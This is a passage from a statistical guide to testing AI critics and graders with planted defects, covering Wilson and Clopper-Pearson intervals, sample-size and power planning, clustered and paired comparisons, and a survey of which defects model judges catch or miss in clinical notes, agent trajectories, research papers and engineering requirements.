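A critic that catches 45 of 50 planted defects has a measured detection rate of 90%. On 50 new defects of the same kind, it might catch 41 or 48. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If many testers repeated the experiment with new defects and each computed a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the critic's true rate.

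The Wilson interval is a good default for detection and false-positive rates. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ drafts, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 45 catches in 50, this becomes $(0.938 \pm 0.092)/1.077$, or about 79% to 96%. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 82% to 98%. It breaks down if the critic catches all 50 defects, because it then gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Wilson's formula gives 93% to 100%.

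These are the Wilson intervals for the invented test of summaries, which had 50 defects for each criterion and 100 clean drafts:

| Criterion | Detection rate | 95% interval | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 88% | 76% to 94% | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Completeness | 48% | 35% to 61% | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| Arithmetic | 80% | 67% to 89% | 2% | 0.6% to 7% |

The critic is clearly worse at completeness than at support or arithmetic. But the test is too small to show whether it catches more support defects than arithmetic defects, and its false-positive rate on support could be twice the measured 5%.

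Smaller tests leave the detection rate very uncertain. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers had found, a rate of 22% with an interval from 6% to 55%.

### When the critic raises no false alarms

A critic that flags none of 100 clean drafts may still have a false-positive rate above zero. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the highest rate $F$ at which a result this good would still have a 2.5% chance of occurring:

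$$(1-F)^{100} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = 1 - 0.025^{1/100} \approx 3.6\%$$

The *rule of three* is a shortcut that puts the upper bound at about $3/n$ after zero events in $n$ drafts, which gives 3% here. This is slightly lower than the exact method's bound because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side (the 3 comes from $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$), whereas the exact method reserves half for a lower bound that isn't needed here.

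The difference between a false-positive rate of 0 and one of 3.6% can matter a lot. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real runs were faulty, all of the step judge's flags would be right at a rate of 0, but only 55% at 3.6%.

Each criterion in a twenty-criterion rubric might need a false-positive rate of 0.26%. To confirm this, the tester would have to see more than 1,100 clean drafts without a false alarm. Measuring how often a clean draft gets any flag takes far fewer drafts. By the rule of three, 60 clean drafts with no flags would put that rate below 5%.

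### Planning the size of a test

To choose the number of defects in advance, the tester can guess the rate and turn the familiar formula around. For a margin of $m$ on either side,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

If the tester expects a detection rate of about 90% and wants a margin of 5 points, $n$ is $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0025$, or about 140 defects. For a rate near 50%, it is about 385. Halving the margin takes four times as many defects. These numbers are for each criterion, so a rubric with twenty criteria would need about 2,800 defects for a 5-point margin at 90% on all of them. Few testers can produce that many, so it makes sense to use most of the defects to test the criteria where a miss would do the most harm.

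It takes more defects to tell two rates apart. Suppose a critic's true detection rate is 80% on one criterion and 90% on another, and the tester plants $n$ defects under each. The *standard error* of the measured gap, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

A measured gap is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gaps vary around the true gap, so the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. This detection probability is called the test's *power*. Setting 0.10 equal to $2.80\sqrt{0.25/n}$ gives $n = 196$, or about 200 defects per group. With only 50 defects per group, the power is about 29%, so the tester would usually miss a real difference of 10 points.

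### Several defects from one source draft

All these formulas assume that each draft is independent of the others. Suppose the tester makes ten defective copies of each of 20 summaries. If one summary is long and technical, the critic may miss the defects in all ten of its copies, so ten copies of one summary tell the tester less than one copy each of ten summaries. The loss depends on the number of copies per source, $m$, and on the *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, which is 0 if verdicts on copies of the same draft are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are always the same. To find the effective number of defects, the tester divides the total by the *design effect*:

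$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten copies per source and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 200 defects provide about as much information as 71 independent ones.

The tester can allow for this without estimating the correlation by using a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw source drafts at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
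2. Take all the copies made from each drawn source and compute the detection rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations in this way because notes from one consultation share a transcript, a clean parent and a list of facts. Zubeldia and colleagues resampled papers, but they had only 15 per field, so the margins of error on their detection rates for each category were often 10 to 19 percentage points. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions caught 91.1% of mathematical errors and Skepthical caught 77.8%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

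If the critic caught every defect, every resample also gives 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width. Mohammadi used Clopper-Pearson bounds in such cases. The bootstrap can also be unstable when there are few sources and the event is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test of an effect on harmful replies, with 84 responses to each of 20 items. Resampling the items raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.18, even though 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. A few resamples had so little variation in harmful replies that their standard errors became unreliable. Adding items would have helped much more than collecting extra responses to the same 20.

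Defects can also depend on each other through their wording. The 50 invented promises in Mohammadi's test came from four sentences. Treating all 50 as independent gives an interval of 8% to 30% for the step judge's detection rate. The judge reliably caught one of the four sentences, so counting sentences instead gives a Wilson interval of 5% to 70%. This wider interval is a better guide to how the judge would do on promises with new wording.

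### Repeated runs of the critic

Running a critic three times on each of 100 drafts gives 300 verdicts, but the sample is still 100 drafts. If all three runs agreed on every draft, counting the verdicts separately would shrink the calculated standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, without adding any information. Researchers call this mistake pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also warns against treating a model's repeated responses as if they came from separate participants.

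Fox and colleagues show how much it can matter whether repeated verdicts on the same note are counted separately. They ran eight versions of a judge three times each on the clinical notes. Two versions, which gave pass/fail verdicts on both accuracy and completeness, seemed to detect omissions. One flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission and 31.8% of clean notes, and the other flagged 42.3% and 32.1%. With all three runs pooled, the gaps were 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors, which would normally count as strong evidence. When they took the majority verdict for each note and counted it once, the gaps fell to 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, neither of which is significant.

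Repeated runs do help with a different kind of uncertainty. A measured rate varies because the tester happened to choose these drafts (*sampling error*) and because the critic may give a different verdict next time (*run-to-run variation*). Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated the two for models that write code. Applied to a critic that reads each of $N$ independent defective drafts $R$ times, their formula for the variance of the detection rate is

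$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the chance of a catch differs from one defect to another, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs on the same defect. Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding defects reduces both.

Suppose a critic always catches 70 of 100 defects, never catches 10, and catches the other 20 half the time. The variance in detection rates between defects, $\sigma_b^2$, is then 0.11, and the average variance between runs on the same defect, $\mu_w$, is 0.05. The margin of error around the 80% detection rate is 7.8 points with one run per defect, 6.8 with five, and 6.5 with infinitely many. The tester could also get a 6.5-point margin by planting about 45 more defects and running the critic once on each of the 145.

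Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model's five runs all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, repeating the runs without limit would have narrowed the interval by at most 14%. They used a setting that keeps a model's output fairly consistent, so repetition might help more with a critic whose verdicts vary more.

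Two or three runs are still worth doing to measure the variation between runs. With two runs, $\mu_w$ is half the share of drafts on which the runs disagree. Some critics vary much more than others. When Fox and colleagues ran their best single-prompt judge three times on the same pairs, the share it ranked correctly (counting ties as half) ranged from 53% to 65%. For a method that checked each fact separately, the range was 77% to 80%.

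If the tester only wants to know how the critic does on these drafts, for instance when using a fixed set to check that an update hasn't made it worse, only run-to-run variation matters. The interval will then be narrower, but it won't apply to new drafts.

Repeating a test on the same day also misses the effect of software updates. After the update in Mohammadi's test, the reply-only judge gave the same verdict on only 289 of 400 runs. The tester should record the software version, model and prompt, and measure the rates again when any of them changes.

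### Comparing two critics on the same drafts

If two critics read the same defective copies, the tester can compare them defect by defect. Here are invented results for 100 defects:

| | Critic B catches it | Critic B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A catches it | 78 | 2 |
| Critic A misses it | 12 | 8 |

Critic A caught 80 of the 100 defects and critic B caught 90. *McNemar's test* uses only the 14 defects that one critic caught and the other missed, because the 86 on which they agree don't show which is better. Critic B alone caught 12 of the 14, and critic A alone caught 2. If the critics were equally good, each of the 14 would be equally likely to have been caught by either one, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be 1.3%, which is the p-value. If critic B alone had caught 20 and critic A alone had caught 10, the totals would still be 90 and 80,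 but the p-value would be about 10%. The tester should therefore keep each critic's verdict on every draft, not just the totals.

Pairing also makes a test cheaper. Let $g$ be the gap between the critics and $d$ the share of defects on which they disagree. The sample-size formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, then comes to

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,(d - g^2)}{g^2}$$

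In the table, $d$ is 0.14 and $g$ is 0.10, so 80% power would take about 100 defects if both critics read the same ones, or about 200 per critic if they read different ones. Across 40 comparisons of language models on shared questions, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

McNemar's test has the same dependence problem as the intervals when several defects come from one source. Fox and colleagues therefore counted each consultation once when they compared two methods of finding omissions, one using a single long prompt and the other a series of model calls. Only the single prompt raised a flag in 25 consultations, and only the series of calls did in 7 (p = 0.002). On a smaller set, the split had been 10 to 3 (p = 0.09). That set was too small to tell the methods apart, but its result could have been misread as showing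 that they were equally good.

The tester also needs to run the same test on the clean drafts. In Fox and colleagues' comparison, the prompt flagged 7 of 112 clean notes and the series of calls flagged 3. Even if the prompt flagged the same 3 notes and 4 more, the p-value would be 0.125. The comparison included enough notes to show that the prompt detects more omissions, but too few to show whether it also raises more false alarms.

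### Testing many criteria at once

Chance differences between critics add up over a rubric, just as false alarms do. With twenty criteria and a 5% threshold for each, two equally good critics have up to a 64% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference if the tests are independent. The *Holm correction* keeps the chance of any such error at or below 5%. The tester sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/k$, the second with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

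For example, suppose the p-values for five criteria are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. The first is below 0.05/5 (0.010) and the second is below 0.05/4 (0.0125), but the third is above 0.05/3 (0.0167), so only the first two differences count as significant, although four of the five p-values are below 0.05.

Fox and colleagues made 24 comparisons to test whether their judges flagged a note more often when a fact was completely gone than when part of it remained. One had a p-value of 0.022, which rose to 0.54 after correction for multiple comparisons. They treat the pattern as suggestive but not established.

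Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons could require up to 2.11 times as many questions for the same power. Testers can reduce this increase by choosing the few criteria that matter most before they see any results and correcting only for those. They can still explore the other criteria, as long as they confirm any surprising difference on new drafts.

### Criteria with few defects

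Some criteria will have only a handful of planted defects because suitable drafts are rare or the defects take an expert to write. If a critic catches four of eight, the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 78%. *Partial pooling* borrows information from the other criteria by pulling each measured rate towards their average. In a simple version, with $x$ catches among $n$ defects and an average rate of $a$ on the other criteria, the estimate is

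$$\frac{x + ka}{n + k}$$

The number $k$ sets how far each criterion's estimate moves toward the average, as if the tester had seen $k$ extra defects with the average result. The tester estimates $k$ from how much the rates vary between criteria beyond what chance would produce. If they vary little, $k$ is large. With an average of 80% and a $k$ of 10, a criterion that catches four defects in eight gets an estimate of 67%. One that catches 40 in 80 gets 53%, because its own data count for more.

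Partial pooling assumes that the criteria are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect the critic to do better or worse on this criterion than on the others. That is often false for a rubric. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of the citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers, but averaged about 73% in the other three categories. If they had planted only nine citation errors and GPT-5.5 had caught two, partial pooling with a $k$ of 10 would have raised the estimate from 22% to 49% and hidden much of the weakness.

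Pooling is safer among criteria that require the same kind of work, such as checking names, dates and figures against a source. Even then, the tester needs more than three or four criteria to estimate $k$ with any confidence, and should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. If a decision depends on a criterion with only eight planted defects, it is better to plant more.

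## Which defects model graders catch and which they miss

Published tests give very different detection rates for model graders, but they agree more closely about which defects are hard to catch. Doddapaneni and colleagues made one of the first broad comparisons in 2024. They planted 1,884 defects of 22 kinds in answers to general questions, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to score each answer on its own. They counted a catch whenever the altered answer scored lower than its clean parent. These are the detection rates for ten kinds of defect under three prompts:

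| Planted defect | Score only | Score with an explanation | Score with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | 86% | 78% | 73% |
| Incoherent passage | 86% | 90% | 52% |
| Wrong formula | 83% | 75% | 69% |
| Wrong calculation | 81% | 75% | 68% |
| Fact turned into its opposite | 43% | 53% | 35% |
| Wrong number in a factual answer | 30% | 41% | 23% |
| Spelling mistakes | 11% | 20% | 4% |
| Wrong order of events | 10% | 25% | 0% |
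| Missing fact | 6% | 36% | 1% |
| Unwarranted assumption | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| Harmless edit (share with a changed score) | 17% | 29% | 4% |

The judge did best on defects it could check by working through the answer. It caught 81% of wrong calculations but only 30% of wrong numbers in factual answers, even though either error may be a single wrong digit. This is probably because the judge can redo a sum, but checking a year requires knowledge that isn't in the answer. It hardly ever detected missing facts. When it gave only a score, it lowered the score for 6% of answers with a missing fact, but changed it for 17% of answers with harmless edits.

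Asking for an explanation raised overall detection of factual defects from 33% to 46%. The share of harmless edits that changed the score rose by almost as much, so most of the gain may be noisier scoring. Missing facts are an exception, because their detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. The rubric prompt caught a smaller share of all ten kinds of defect than the score-only prompt. It allowed only three scores, so one missing fact may not be enough to lower an answer from a 3 to a 2.

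Showing the judge the original answer as a reference helped a great deal. GPT-4 Turbo then gave less than full marks to 89% of answers with factual defects and 96% of those with reasoning defects, but also to 37% of the harmless edits. Llama 3 70B marked down at least 95% of the defective answers in every group, but it also marked down 87% of the harmless edits.

These models are long out of date, so the ranking of defects by how often they were caught matters more than the detection rates themselves. Later studies have confirmed part of that ranking and complicated the rest.

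### Missing content

Fox and colleagues built their pairs of clinical notes to compare omissions with other errors. They made eight judges from the same GPT-family model, one for each combination of three choices. All the judges checked whether the transcript supported the note, and half also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a pass/fail verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

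The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its clean parent. Ties count as half, so a coin flip would get 50%.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Added or altered content: once / eight times | Omissions: once / eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | pass/fail | 87.5% / 90.4% | 50.0% / 50.9% |
| Support | score | 91.1% / 94.4% | 54.9% / 58.2% |
| Support and completeness | pass/fail | 79.2% / 86.9% | 53.9% / 59.1% |
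| Support and completeness | score | 89.5% / 93.9% | 58.5% / 63.4% |

The judges correctly ranked 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the pairs with omissions. Half of the judges were not told to check completeness, and a note can leave something out and still be fully supported. The judges that were told to check it are a fairer test, and they correctly ranked 54% to 63% of the omission pairs. The instruction improved a judge's result by only 4 to 8 points.

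These figures come from comparing two versions of the same note, but a user has only one. On single notes, the best design flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. Changing the threshold wouldn't help much, because none of the eight designs had an area under the ROC curve above 0.575. That area is 0.5 for a critic that can't separate defective notes from clean ones at any threshold, and 1 for a perfect critic.

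The best design did poorly even when the missing fact was critical and its absence could change what the next clinician does. It ranked 68% of those pairs correctly, compared with 59% when the missing fact was of middling importance and 57% when it was peripheral. An overly strict standard might explain some of the misses on less important facts, because the fact sheets listed more than a clinician would normally write down, and a judge could reasonably decide that a missing detail wasn't important.

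How thoroughly the fact was removed mattered at least as much. The same design ranked 69% of pairs correctly when the removal was complete, 61% when a fragment remained and 53% when the note still stated the fact somewhere else. The 53% may not be a failure, since those notes arguably still record the fact.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness with omissions in four other judges: one they use in their own commercial evaluations, one that scores several qualities separately, one that writes a checklist for each consultation, and one that uses the best single prompt they could write by hand. These judges correctly ranked 74% to 89% of pairs with added or altered content, but only 52% to 65% of pairs with omissions. The exception was a judge that lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each one in the note.

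Fox and colleagues also ran two of the eight designs on a model from Google's Gemini family, using the same prompts. It correctly ranked 95% and 96% of pairs with added or altered content, compared with 55% and 68% of pairs with omissions. On single notes, it did somewhat better than the GPT-family model. When the instructions mentioned completeness, it flagged 19% to 21% of notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of clean ones. The GPT-family judges answered without reasoning first, an option the Gemini model didn't offer, so the improvement could come from the extra reasoning rather than the model family.

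Poor detection of missing content has the broadest support of any pattern in this literature, and it also appears outside medicine. AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, gave models an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding inserted text, and on average 56.9% lower at finding removed text. The seven errors that every reviewer missed in Litvak's psychology papers were also deletions.

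Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. Models are usually said to miss omissions because an omission leaves nothing in the draft to examine, but if that were a problem for any reader, the physicians should have found omissions harder to catch than factual errors. The comparison is only suggestive, because messages to patients are much shorter than a consultation transcript and nobody has given physicians and models the same drafts.

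### Faults in an agent's actions

Ghafouri ran six open-weight models as judges on the agent trajectories from the simulated health-record system, varying both the instructions and how much of the record each judge saw. This produced 32,112 verdicts in all. The table shows averages for the six judges when they had instructions to check each step:

| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | False-positive rate |
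|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's final answer | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests and orders | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| Also the system's responses | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |

As in Mohammadi's customer-support test, a judge that reads only the answer can't detect faults that leave it unchanged. But the judges also failed on faults that did change the answer. An answer that gives the wrong potassium level looks just like one that gives the right level unless the judge can see the laboratory result. The judges flagged more than half of the correct trajectories without that evidence and 7% with it.

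The wording of the instructions had much less effect. When the evidence stayed the same, replacing a general assessment with a step-by-step check or a clinical safety checklist changed paired discrimination by at most 10 points.

Even when given all the information, the judges clearly missed some types of defects. The table compares their detection rates with those of two programs: the benchmark's own grader, which has access to reference answers, and Ghafouri's rule-based checker, which uses only the health record.

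| Fault | Number | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based checker | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
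| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% | 100% |

The average judge caught 93% to 99% of wrong doses, units and patients, but only 49% of misreported values, even though the correct value is in the record a few lines above the wrong one. Paired discrimination for misreported values was about zero when judges couldn't see the system's responses, about 63 points when they could, and 45 points when they also saw the agent's reasoning. The judges may have taken that reasoning as support for the value the agent reported, but Ghafouri's test doesn't establish the cause of the drop.

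Majority voting made detection of misreported values worse. When most judges miss the same kind of fault, the vote overrules the few that notice it. Combining the majority vote with the rule-based checker worked much better and caught 97% of all faults, because the checker and the judges tended to miss different ones. But the checker's perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because Ghafouri also used it to select the clean trajectories, and its rules directly cover most of the faults planted later.

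In some misses, the model identified the defect in its explanation or reasoning but not in its final verdict or answer. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts on misreported values and found the contradiction with the record mentioned in nine of them. Doddapaneni and colleagues also found explanations that mentioned a planted error even though the score hadn't dropped, and Chen, Wu and Chang found models that identified a missing detail in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The three tests used different models and tasks, so a tester should expect to see this elsewhere. A detection rate based on a critic's verdicts can therefore be lower than one based on its comments. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' test, though, counting errors mentioned in explanations raised the detection rate only a little, so most of their judges' misses were failures to notice the error.

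The judges caught 95% of the skipped laboratory checks, which seems to contradict the evidence on missing content. One likely reason they caught so many is that a skipped check leaves an order in the record with nothing to justify it, whereas a clinical note that never mentions an allergy may look complete.

The 95% detection rate also needs correcting for flags unrelated to the fault. Ghafouri reports paired discrimination of 45 to 74 points for faults involving missing steps or misused evidence, so the judges must also have flagged at least 21% of the clean parents, compared with 6% of clean trajectories overall. Across the study, paired discrimination was 22 points lower for missing steps than for wrong patients, doses and units, the reverse of what Ghafouri had predicted. Missing steps were harder for these judges too, though the gap was smaller than in clinical notes.

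The six judges also differed from one another:

| Judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 77 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 81 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 67 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 81 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 73 points |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 69 points |

The larger gpt-oss model's detection rate was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but it also raised far more false alarms. Their $d'$ values are almost the same (2.8 and 2.9), so the larger model may catch more mainly because it flags more readily. The confidence scores that the models gave with their verdicts are evidence against this explanation, because the larger model's scores separate faulty trajectories from clean ones better.

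MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, did worse than the general model. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. This shows that a tester can't assume medical training makes a judge better, though nine cases from one simulated system aren't enough to conclude that it makes judges worse.

### Citations, numbers and mathematics in research papers

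Zubeldia and colleagues planted the same four categories of error in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, which helps to separate a reviewer's weaknesses from the difficulty of the subject. The table gives detection rates for five reviewers that all worked from versions of the same long instructions, with astrophysics first and machine learning second:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues |
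|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% / 58% | 79% / 84% | 55% / 78% | 58% / 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% / 27% | 58% / 58% | 45% / 62% | 36% / 58% |
| Claude Code | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% |
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% |

All five reviewers caught a smaller share of citation errors than of any other kind, in both fields. As with the misreported laboratory values, a reviewer needs something to check the claim against, and a paper doesn't contain the works it cites. Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, did much better than the others in astrophysics but not in machine learning.

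Zubeldia and colleagues offer two reasons for this. Someone who knew the field could catch 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors without looking anything up, for example because a paper credited a famous method to the wrong source, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better, since they caught more of the errors that should have required reading the cited paper. The two sets of errors may differ in other ways, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine-learning ones. But Skepthical caught citation errors at nearly the same rate in both fields, which fits the idea that retrieval makes up for what a model doesn't know.

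Access to evidence wasn't enough if the reviewer didn't use it. Claude Code could download papers from arXiv, but its records for astrophysics show that it never did. It did write and run 21 scripts to check calculations. Its detection rate in astrophysics was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical errors than that of a single call to the same model. With a one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and caught 42% of the numerical errors, less than half its rate with the long instructions.

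OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from machine-learning conferences, caught only 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers. It may have learned to imitate the style of reviews without learning to check papers, or it may be too small for the task.

Flags were least reliable for mathematics. With all the reviewers pooled except the two small open models, adjudicators judged 30% of the mathematical objections to unaltered astrophysics papers to be false, and 67% of those to unaltered machine learning papers. For general issues, the figure was 3%. Mathematics accounted for half of the false flags in both fields, even though some reviewers had caught most of the planted mathematical errors. A user who saw only the detection rates might therefore put too much trust in the mathematical objections.

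These percentages are shares of flags, so they don't show how many papers received a false mathematical objection. The categories also had different adjudicators. Language models judged the general objections without software to check them and may have been easier to persuade, which would make those objections look more reliable than they are. No other study here breaks down wrong flags this way, so the result needs repeating, with one adjudicator for all four categories.

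### Obvious defects and harmful ones

Zubeldia and colleagues found that almost every reviewer caught more blatant errors than subtle ones. The three strongest reviewers still caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the two small open models caught less than 5% of the blatant ones. In their test, "severe" mostly means easy to spot. For example, readers can easily notice percentages that add up to more than 100, even if nobody relies on those figures.

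There is weaker evidence that critics are better at catching harmful errors. Fox and colleagues found that critics were modestly better at catching clinically important omissions, but only in the best of their eight designs. In Ghafouri's test, paired discrimination was 16 points higher for the most dangerous faults than for the rest, but nine of the 12 most dangerous faults were wrong doses, which the judges caught easily at any severity. To test whether a critic is better at catching dangerous errors, a tester needs to plant dangerous and harmless versions of the same kind of error, such as a tenfold overdose of a risky drug and of a safe one.

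### Comparing graders with expert labels

A tester can also get rates for each criterion without planting defects, by asking experts to label existing drafts. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, did this for engineering requirements, which state what a new system must do. Three evaluators, two with decades of experience, assessed 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. They judged each one separately against seven criteria from a standard handbook, then agreed on final labels.

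Shefa and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the 13 requirements 100 times. In the median run, it found 33% of the problems the experts had identified, with a false-positive rate of 11%. The results varied greatly by criterion. The paper gives only rates, so we calculated the counts in this table from them. With 13 requirements, for example, a false-positive rate of 9% must be one in 11.

| Criterion: the requirement is... | Requirements that break it | Median detection rate | Requirements that meet it | Median false-positive rate |
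|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 1 | 0% | 12 | 17% |
| Correct (matches the need behind it) | 9 | 11% | 4 | 0% |
| Appropriate in its level of detail | 2 | 50% | 11 | 0% |
| Complete | 2 | 50% | 11 | 9% |
| Singular (states one thing) | 2 | 50% | 11 | 18% |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 50% | 9 | 33% |
| Conforming to a standard pattern | 10 | 50% | 3 | 67% |

Shefa and colleagues emphasise that the model never found a problem with necessity. However, that result comes from testing a single requirement 100 times, so it shows that the model reliably misses one problem but says little about necessity in general. The 67% false-positive rate for conformity likewise comes from two of three requirements. The result for correctness is firmer because it covers nine problems, of which the model usually caught only one. To judge correctness, the model has to compare a requirement with the need it came from.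 This is similar to checking a citation or a laboratory value, except that here the model was given the project description.

The overall false-positive rate is misleadingly low because Shefa and colleagues counted "no issues" and "unsure of category" as two additional criteria. The experts never used either label and the model seldom did, which added many correct passes. On the seven real criteria, the average rates imply a false-positive rate of about 15%.

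The experts may also have missed something or applied a criterion more leniently than the model did. An edit that makes a clear requirement ambiguous would leave less room for dispute. Detection also depends on the difficulty of the drafts. All ten models that Shefa and colleagues tested found a larger share of the problems in a second set of 20 requirements, which student engineers with no training in the subject had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5's detection rate, for instance, rose from 47% to 61%.

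Expert labels give some independent support for the results on clinical notes. Fox and colleagues tested their best design on 300 passages from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians have marked the errors, all of them substitutions. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the judge caught 51% of the errors. The area under the curve was 0.81, compared with 0.575 for omissions in the main test. Fox and colleagues also cite DeLucia and colleagues (2026), who compared judges' verdicts on the completeness of medical chatbots' answers with clinicians' verdicts and found the judges at or slightly above chance. DeLucia and colleagues didn't test added or altered content, so their result supports the finding that judges are weak on completeness but not the comparison with other errors.

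### Reversing the criterion

Planted-defect tests change the draft and keep the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) also kept the answer and changed the criterion. They sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with clinician-written criteria for each one. One small model reversed a criterion for each conversation, and another, Qwen2.5 7B, judged the same answer against both versions. It should have passed each answer on exactly one version.

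The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when the answers came from a Gemma model and 32.2% when they came from a Llama model. These rates are probably low because the judge rarely passed an answer, rather than because it ignored the criterion. With the Gemma answers, it gave a fail under both versions of the criterion in 824 cases and a pass under both in only 8. It failed at least 87% of the answers whichever version it applied, so there were few passes to reverse.

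A grader that failed an answer on both the original and reversed versions of a criterion may sometimes have been right. Suppose a criterion says that the answer "gives the correct starting dose" and the reversed version says that it "gives an incorrect starting dose". An answer that names no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand to confirm that the meaning had been reversed, but two criteria can have opposite meanings without covering every possible answer.

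They also ran a test closer to the usual kind, keeping the criterion and having a model write one answer that met it and one that broke it. In 493 pairs, the outcomes were as follows:

| | Judge fails the good answer | Judge passes the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge fails the bad answer | 112 | 186 |
| Judge passes the bad answer | 88 | 107 |

The judge got both answers right in 37.7% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. It marked 60% of the bad answers and 41% of the good ones as failing, so its paired discrimination was 20 points. Some of the good answers may not have met the criterion, since a small model wrote them. Even so, this judge had little ability to apply the criteria.

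Before running these two tests, Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone. Its accuracy, averaged over passes and failures, was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. They ran the two tests to find out whether the wording itself influences the judge or some criteria are harder to meet than others. Even with a perfect judge, "mentions seeing a doctor" and "gives the exact dose for a child of this weight" would have different pass rates.

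All these results come from one small, old judge, and stronger models may follow a reversed criterion much better. The method is still easy to add to a planted-defect test because it needs no new drafts. The tester should reverse each criterion with a plain negation, such as "does not give the correct starting dose", so that every draft meets exactly one of the two versions.

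## Changing the critic in response to the results

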